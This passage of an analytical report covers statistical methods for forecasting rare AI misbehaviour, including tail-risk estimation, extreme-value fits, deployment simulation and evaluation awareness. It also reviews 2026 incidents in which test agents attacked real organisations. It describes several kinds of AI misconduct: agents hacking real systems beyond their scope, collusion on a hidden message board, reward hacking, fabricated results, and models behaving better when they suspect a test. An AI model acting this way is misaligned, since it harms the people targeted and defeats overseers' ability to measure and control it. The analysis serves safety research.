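Making the dangerous situation more common is often easier than making the agent more dangerous. Suppose 10% of the company's projects have a credential within reach, and the agent can't take the unauthorised action without one. The company could run all 3,000 tests in those projects. If every run is clean, the upper limit on the action's rate is 0.1% for those projects and 0.01% across all projects, a tenth of the limit if the tests had followed the ordinary mix. This is importance sampling applied to the environment, with a weight of 0.1.

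Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this for self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test, and weighted the results to correct for how rarely ordinary drivers make them. The training ignored uneventful moments and concentrated on those in which a crash was possible. The simulated drivers behaved normally most of the time, which limits the growth of the weights. The researchers tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, feeding simulated traffic to its software, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same gain applied to deaths, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

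The correction depends on knowing how often ordinary drivers make each manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues could learn this from recordings of real traffic. A company testing a software agent would need comparable data on how often its projects expose credentials, how often repairs are impossible and what its programmers write in their instructions. Without these data, the company could estimate the risk within each situation but not the overall rate.

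### Estimating risk from a network's weights

All of these methods rely on seeing the action at least occasionally, if only in a modified model or an unusual environment. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, wants to estimate the action's probability by analysing the network instead. The motivating case in its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might pass billions of tests, but it would probably make a mistake occasionally. A method that could detect the tiny probability of such a mistake would distinguish this system from a harmless one.

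The proposal gives the example of an action that is catastrophic only if 20 internal features of the network are active at once, where each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which can be calculated without ever seeing an input that activates them all. But if a single cause activates all of them together in one input in 10,000, the probability is at least 10⁻⁴. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the analysis accounts for what the features have in common.

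*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared estimation methods on language models with one to four layers, for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each model always produced its most probable token, so the only randomness was in the choice of input. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that led to the rare output, was more accurate than extrapolating from the network's internal activity, and both were better than plain sampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, the team then turned to simpler networks.

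Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, report the first clear success. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network, with random weights and no training. Their method starts from the distribution of inputs and, without running the network, calculates the approximate averages, variances and correlations of its activity layer by layer, along with further terms that measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve.

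In the test on rare events, the network had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the method used about as much computation as plain sampling with 5,695 samples. The method's relative error was below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000, a hundred times lower than 5,695 samples can usefully measure. At those probabilities, plain sampling did worse than guessing zero. The method outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

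The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at estimating average outputs. The method also often takes longer to run, although it needs fewer arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center has launched a contest for better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest also starts with random networks.

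Training creates the main obstacle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, but a few complicated ones may matter much more in a trained network. The researchers hope to identify these by monitoring the network as it trains. One of them writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they do not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

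The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, shows how much work remains. The organisation says that even matching the accuracy of random sampling for one network with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". The language models that Angell and colleagues tested have between one billion and 14 billion parameters.

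## Forecasting behaviour after release

A rate measured in testing is a good forecast only if the agent meets similar situations after release, and it will usually meet far more of them. Researchers have checked two forecasting methods against larger or later measurements. Extreme-value forecasting extrapolates from a small sample of queries to a much larger sample of the same kind. Deployment simulation replays real conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves.

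### The worst query among many

If a thousand test queries produce no harmful answer, some of them may still have come much closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with each query's elicitation probability. They then forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
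- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one occurrence when the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For the build agent, a query could be a project together with the programmer's instructions. Its elicitation probability would be the share of runs from that starting point in which the agent uses the credential. Worst-query risk would then be this probability for the most dangerous project, and aggregate risk would be the company's chance of having any incident.

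Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably contain none of them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate those probabilities. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three families of distribution, including the Gumbel, much as averages tend towards a bell curve.

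Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1. If the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, then for large ψ

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest test scores by least squares. With 1,000 test queries, those scores run from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. Extending the line to the top 1 in 100,000 gives the forecast score for the worst query among 100,000.

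Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 1%. A tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces −log p from 6.9 to 4.6, which is about two thirds of its previous value. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase will multiply −log p by two thirds again.

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
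|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 26% (forecast) |

The same line gives the other two quantities. About one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%. If the line describes all the queries, not just the riskiest, the average elicitation probability is about 1 in 15,000. In a deployment of 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one occurrence of the behaviour is then about 49%, although the worst query has a probability of only 4.6%.

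The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the highest-scoring of the 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 13% to 4.4%. If the probability were 2%, the forecast would rise to 29%. The ten highest scores always cover a tenfold range in rank, so extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 100,000 extends the line over twice the range used to fit it, measured on a logarithmic scale.

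The line may also bend. Jones and colleagues defend the Gumbel form partly by comparing a search through more queries for the worst one to further training of a language model, where prediction error falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. The analogy makes the form plausible, but the theorem describes what happens as samples grow without limit and doesn't establish whether 1,000 queries are enough. If no project could raise the build agent's probability of using the credential above 5%, the forecast of 13% would be too high. It would be too low if one project in 20,000 combined an exposed credential with an urgent deadline, and the agent used the credential half the time in such projects. A test of 1,000 projects would have a 95% chance of including none of them.

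### Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous information. For each of 19 chemical and biological questions, they had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. They then used a model's token probabilities to calculate, without sampling, how likely it was to give one particular harmful answer. Finally, they divided the queries into small test sets and much larger sets that stood in for deployment.

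Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and works out the expected maximum. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time. It performs worse because the many ordinary queries determine the shape of its curve but contain little information about the most dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues report the average errors as logarithms, and the table converts them into factors.

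| Quantity forecast for harmful information | Typical error of the Gumbel-tail fit | Typical error of the log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 times | 240 times |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |

The typical error was a factor of 47, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved extremely small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

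The probability of one exact sentence is only a stand-in for the probability of harmful help, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a telltale keyword. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the method correctly predicted this 75% of the time.

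### Forecasting power-seeking choices

The second set of tests is closer to the build agent's case, because the queries were not attempts to misuse the model. Developers often specialise a language model with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions that describe its role. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 of these prompts, covering 21 fields of work, 15 tones and several levels of detail. They wanted to know whether any of these ordinary roles would lead the model to make choices its developers would not want.

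They tested one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 107 two-choice questions. Of these, 41 were about gaining power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either create new policies, which counts as the power-seeking answer, or analyse data for existing ones. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

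The Gumbel-tail fit forecast the highest such probability with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. Its forecasts were too low in 24% of cases, compared with about 90% for the log-normal model. However, the average error includes questions on which some test prompt had already made the misaligned answer the more likely one, so a developer would not need a forecast to notice the problem.

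For the remaining questions, where the misaligned answer never reached 50% in the test, the average error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal model. Errors this large matter near 50%, where the language model's more likely answer changes. If the forecast is 45% and the true figure is 59%, the developer will wrongly expect the acceptable answer to be more likely under every system prompt.

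Jones and colleagues also forecast how many system prompts would make the model give the misaligned answer, using only tests in which none had done so. The typical error was a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal model. If the true figure were one prompt in 20,000, a typical forecast might be one in 1,800 or one in 220,000. When they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3.4. Some of the error therefore comes from which queries are in the test, and a developer could reduce it by testing more queries.

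The Gumbel-tail fit lost its advantage on broader measures. For sets of ten questions on the same trait, Jones and colleagues calculated each prompt's average and lowest probability of a misaligned answer. The average errors were 7 points for the Gumbel-tail fit and 6 for the log-normal model, possibly because averaging over ten questions evens out extreme answers and leaves less of a tail for the method to use.

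These results are good evidence that this model's answers to this kind of question have a smooth tail, but much weaker evidence about power-seeking actions. Jones and colleagues warn that the questions are few and synthetic, and that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. Some questions also measure something milder than their label suggests. For example, a consultant who offers to draft new policies is not necessarily seeking power. Unlike the model in this experiment, the build agent would have to act over several steps, finding the credential, working out what it opens and deciding to use it.

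### The assumption that queries stay the same

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries are random draws from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because both sets came from the same 100,000 queries. To meet the assumption in practice, a company would have to draw its test queries from past use or a small trial. Even then, the distribution can change after release, because attackers adapt to a model's defences and people find new uses for a more capable model.

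Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes using a few thousand queries to forecast the risk from millions. The tests of worst-query risk stopped at 90,000 queries because generating more true values would have been too expensive. Jones and colleagues argue that going further requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is correct, but a deployment of a billion queries can include situations that are absent from a hundred thousand. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which of two models should search for dangerous queries, they also found that the method tended to overestimate, and by more the further it extrapolated.

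### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with recent conversations between users and the current model. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model grades the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the grading model examines the new model's replies to real users.

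The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and nine covered what they call misalignment, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The sample excluded business customers, API use, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

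For GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses, publishing the forecasts and scoring rules before they looked at the results. They predicted that the simulation would beat two simpler forecasts. The no-change forecast sets each rate equal to the previous model's rate. The challenging-prompts forecast estimates rates in real use from failure rates on OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The comparison with the challenging-prompts forecast was possible for only nine categories of harmful content.

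The score measures how improbable each forecast made the outcome. If K of N replies turn out to be bad and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the simulation had no real advantage.

| Forecasts | Categories in which the simulation beat no change | p-value | Categories in which it beat challenging prompts | p-value |
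|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the researchers corrected errors in both baselines | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The main hypothesis failed because the simulation did not beat the forecast of no change. The blinded forecasts of 20 April came from an improved simulation that the researchers built after the release, so OpenAI could not have used them when deciding whether to release the model. The team had not seen the outcomes, however, and so could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. The forecasts of 6 March had no statistically significant advantage over either baseline. Williams and colleagues say that even the final result against challenging prompts does not count as confirmation, because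 they made the last corrections after seeing the data.

The simulation's failure to beat the no-change forecast is also weak evidence that it is worse. Under this scoring rule, common kinds of misbehaviour count for much more than rare ones, so a few categories decided the result. The simulation did badly on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 322. Without that category, it would have beaten the no-change forecast on average.

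### When the simulation predicted the right direction

The most favourable result is for predicting the direction of change. For harmful content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. The cases come from three releases, two of which the researchers analysed retrospectively. Only four of the cases are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four and the challenging prompts in two.

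Three of the six wrong forecasts from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts on that topic, so each of these forecasts was a tie, which counted as wrong. This is a weakness of tests that a model can pass perfectly, though a tie is less misleading than a forecast in the wrong direction.

A developer also can't know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16, a much smaller advantage for the simulation. Its rate forecasts were also more useful when the change was large. For GPT-5.4, they were closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation seems to add its own error, which outweighs its benefits when little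 has changed.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The forecast and real rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). This correlation is limited evidence of accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that preserves this order will correlate well.

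### The calculator error

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI regards this as reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in the training reward. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast of 11 per 100,000 was also too low, but much closer.

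To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on those from the previous model, GPT-5.2. This splits the error into two factors:

(forecast / real rate) = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor on the right measures the effect of changes in what users ask. The second measures how much the simulation differs from the real product when the model and the conversations are the same. The two can cancel, for instance if users' requests become twice as risky and the simulation also doubles the rate of misbehaviour.

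Differences between the simulation and the real product caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. Changes in the conversations can account for a factor of at most 2.5 of that, so the simulation must have understated the rate at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since corrected.

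This is encouraging for the method, because software is easier to fix than a change in users' behaviour. But the fix would not make every forecast reliable. The researchers also found that rates often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it, partly because the model's standing instructions were updated. A single forecast rate will therefore stay accurate for only a limited time, even if the simulation is exact.

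The simulation was more successful at revealing that calculator hacking existed. An automated search of simulated replies from GPT-5.1 picked out the behaviour, so the researchers could have found it before release. However, they ran this test in hindsight, on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, as they had predicted. With 700,000 conversations, they claim to rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. The claim assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more examples, and that there are at most ten new kinds.

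### When a model recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose the build agent uses the credential in 1 of every 1,000 runs that it takes to be real work, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of evaluation runs and 5% of real runs, it will use the credential in 1 of every 100,000 evaluation runs and 95 of every 100,000 real runs.

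Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model the transcript of a conversation and asked it whether the conversation was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test of its alignment. They also searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or score the model.

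| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The simulation thus removes most of the obvious clues. The first row overstates how much awareness affects behaviour in traditional tests, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The classifier relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it labelled as tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for homework help.

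In all three rows, awareness was lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models suspect a test when they meet tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it. This could explain the difference if the simulation contained fewer surprises. If the suggestion is right, a model might also behave better than usual in real use when its tools fail, and a forecaster would want the simulation to reproduce that.

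The last two rows depend on the model's reasoning being an honest and readable record. So do several of the misbehaviour graders, since a grader can identify a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was false. This dependence has become a larger problem with OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, the news site Transformer reported that Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor. It also reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found higher rates of evaluation awareness in Astra. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

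### Coding agents with simulated tools

A chatbot's next reply is easy to regenerate, but a coding agent's next turn may involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and servers that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the commands' results.

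The researchers used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. To judge realism, they showed a GPT-5.4 model a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator ran without additional resources, the model mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

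This shows that the simulation was plausible to one language model, the same one that produced the simulated results. A plausible result can still be wrong. If the build agent tries the administrator's credential, the simulator has to supply the server's response. Both "access granted" and "access denied" look realistic, and the agent's next action may depend entirely on which one it receives. The simulator can copy the response from the original record only if the earlier agent tried the same credential.

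A better check is to simulate a model already in use and compare its simulated and real misbehaviour rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company then applied the method to GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and forecast slightly more misalignment than with GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. The more common failures included ignoring the user's limits on code changes and acting when the user had only asked a question. The rate of misbehaviour at the second-highest of five severity levels was 0.01% for both models, and no case reached the highest level.

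At a rate of 0.01%, a million agent turns would include about 100 cases at the second-highest level. The grader also has to detect them. OpenAI tested it on 21 real transcripts that people had placed at that level, and it flagged 97.6% of them over repeated attempts. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the grader's instructions, to imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, the grader gave fewer than half of such cases the correct severity. It still placed 95% no more than one level too low, so a reviewer who also read the milder cases could have found most of them.

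### Later use at OpenAI, and by outsiders

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses the method for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship at the time. It compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's real rates, so that errors common to both simulations cancel. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. It used a significance threshold of 10% without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

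In the same document, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 times from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. This figure excludes error from changes in what users ask, so it isn't comparable with the earlier median of 1.5. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The drawback of improving the simulation frequently is that each improvement removes the chance to test earlier forecasts.

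In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A comparison like this can be right even if both rates are wrong, provided the simulation distorts them equally. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so equal distortion is doubtful if the grader relied on that reasoning.

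Researchers outside OpenAI have no access to its private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses whether public data could serve instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public conversations, they also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could therefore detect large differences between models, but small ones would be hard to separate from the error.

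### Ordinary rates and rare failures

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 9.5% chance of including it. OpenAI says that the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends continuing to use other tests designed for rare and severe failures.

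Extreme-value forecasting can estimate the rate of a behaviour that never appeared in the test, but whether it works depends on how the risk is spread over the queries. A rate of one in ten million could mean that one conversation in ten million always triggers the failure, or that every conversation has a one-in-ten-million chance of triggering it. If only one kind of conversation triggers it and no milder version exists, the ten highest scores in a small test won't help predict it. If every conversation carries the same tiny risk, sampling answers will give an estimate of zero for each one, so the tester would need to calculate the probability directly from the model. The method works best between these extremes, when the test includes some moderately risky queries and the most dangerous queries are more extreme versions of them.

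A developer could combine the methods by having the new model answer each replayed conversation many times and fitting the tail to the results. The conversations would then be realistic, and the forecast could cover more conversations than were sampled. This would take a lot of compute, since measuring an elicitation probability of 0.1% to within about 30% takes around 10,000 answers per conversation, or ten million for 1,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for it afterwards (importance sampling), and cite Jones and colleagues among the work they could build on.

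Even the combined method would depend on old conversations between people and an earlier model, and a more capable successor may receive longer tasks and more access. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these failures, and it paused access to the model. If a company first connects its build agent to a shared server on the day of release, no earlier conversation will contain a credential for that server, so neither method could estimate how often the agent will use one.

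## The incidents of 2026 compared with the models' assumptions

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real computer systems without authorisation. Most of the tests asked an agent to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The objectives were only partly specified. Anthropic did not state in any of its prompts which systems were in scope, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people. The published counts and conditions are detailed enough to check several of the stochastic models' assumptions.

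### Two rates with different denominators

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations. The rate is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs (95% interval 0.4 to 6). AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and its *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (8%, interval about 4% to 15%).

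The second rate is almost 4,000 times the first, but we can learn very little about the models from this comparison. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was involved in both sets of incidents.

| | Anthropic's review | AISI's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake, in an unstated number of runs | Open on purpose in every run |
| Developers' cyber safeguards | Off in the runs with incidents | Off |
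| Events counted | Access gained to a real system | Unsanctioned actions, including failed attempts |
| Unit | Incidents, one of which covered four runs | Runs |

Safeguards probably don't explain the gap, since both organisations had switched them off. Counting runs instead of incidents also explains little of it. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, which raises its rate to 4.3 per 100,000.

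Exposure could explain far more. An agent with no connection to the internet can't attack anyone on it, and Anthropic described the 141,006 runs only as ones where Claude "could have obtained internet access". It did not state in July how many had live access, and the summary of its September assessment gives no figure either. The rate per exposed run would be 0.6% if 1,000 runs had live access, and 6%, close to AISI's, if only 100 did. Even with a connection, most agents may have stayed inside the simulation. Irregular, which built the evaluations, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the vast majority of runs in one affected evaluation did.

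AISI's 8% is an average over seven models, so it depends on which models were tested. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44.

### A count that went up on a second look

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. The four incidents occurred in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

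Seven runs in 481 million is 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate per run. The number of known incidents had risen, so the rate fell only because it was calculated over far more runs. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts, about 2%, showed enough signs of internet access to be examined more closely.

The larger scan identified all four known incidents. But a scan with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four 5% of the time, so this record does not rule out a poor detector. Anthropic also knew about all four before the scan began. Outsiders have found more incidents elsewhere. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces unauthorised agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months or more before the incidents already reported, and links at least some of it to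 OpenAI's agents.

The interval around Anthropic's first rate needs a further correction because it treats the three incidents as independent. One partner built all the evaluations involved, and in each the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. If one mistake made all three July incidents possible, it is reasonable to count them as one event, and the interval becomes 0.02 to 4 per 100,000 runs.

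### Agents that could not finish the task

In the Markov chain for the build agent, an unauthorised action could follow only from the blocked state. Many of the real incidents fit that structure. AISI found that a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. In Anthropic's January incident, the model made its own task unsolvable by giving the target a wrong address, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July also had impossible tasks.

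This supports giving "blocked" a state of its own, but estimating the hazard in that state would also require the number of blocked runs in which nothing happened. AISI notes that some agents acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so being blocked doesn't fully explain the behavior.

The Markov assumption fits the incidents less well. In October, Anthropic published a review of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it very hard to get the model to abandon an attack it had begun, even by pointing out that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. A Markov model therefore needs separate states for an agent that has begun an attack and one that is merely stuck, even if both face the same obstacle.

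### A wrong goal, a wrong belief or an unlucky draw

Anthropic restarted its models partway through the recorded runs and edited the evidence available to them, to distinguish indifference to authorisation from a mistaken belief about the situation.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, as we would expect if it had been acting on that mistaken assumption.

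Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. As the evidence against this grew stronger, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It fits poorly with the standard models, in which an agent forms beliefs from its observations and then chooses actions according to its goal. Here, pursuing the task seems to have shaped what Mythos 5 believed, so a forecaster could not estimate its beliefs and its goal separately.

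The third case shows that one run is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic took this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. When Anthropic later restarted the run, the model continued the attack in most of the repeats. If it continues 70% of the time, for example, there is a 30% chance that it will stop in any single run.

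### Why one agent's rate does not predict a crowd

OpenAI's agents caused the largest incident. In early July the company launched tens of thousands of them on a hacking benchmark, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

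A simple shared-cause model shows why testing one agent at a time could not have predicted this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of setting up a shared channel. If a channel exists, 6% of the agents find it (1,200 out of an assumed 20,000 launched by OpenAI), and 58% of those join an attack (700 out of 1,200).

| Agents running together | Chance that a channel appears | Number that join if it does | Average number that join |
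|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 35 | 3.3 |
| 20,000 | 86% | 700 | 605 |

An evaluator who tests agents one at a time will never see one join a channel. If she tests them in groups of 100 and multiplies the average number of participants by 200, she will forecast 7 participants among 20,000 agents, when the true average is 605. For small groups, the average grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, because adding agents makes a channel more likely to appear and also gives it a larger audience.

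Knowing the right average, 3% per agent, would not help much either, because the number that join is either zero or close to 700.

The real agents were even less independent than this, because whether they joined depended on what the others were doing. Of 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way, over 90% quickly took part. If each had chosen independently, at the overall rate of 58%, we would expect 311 to join, give or take about 20. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they expected it to help the group. These counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts.

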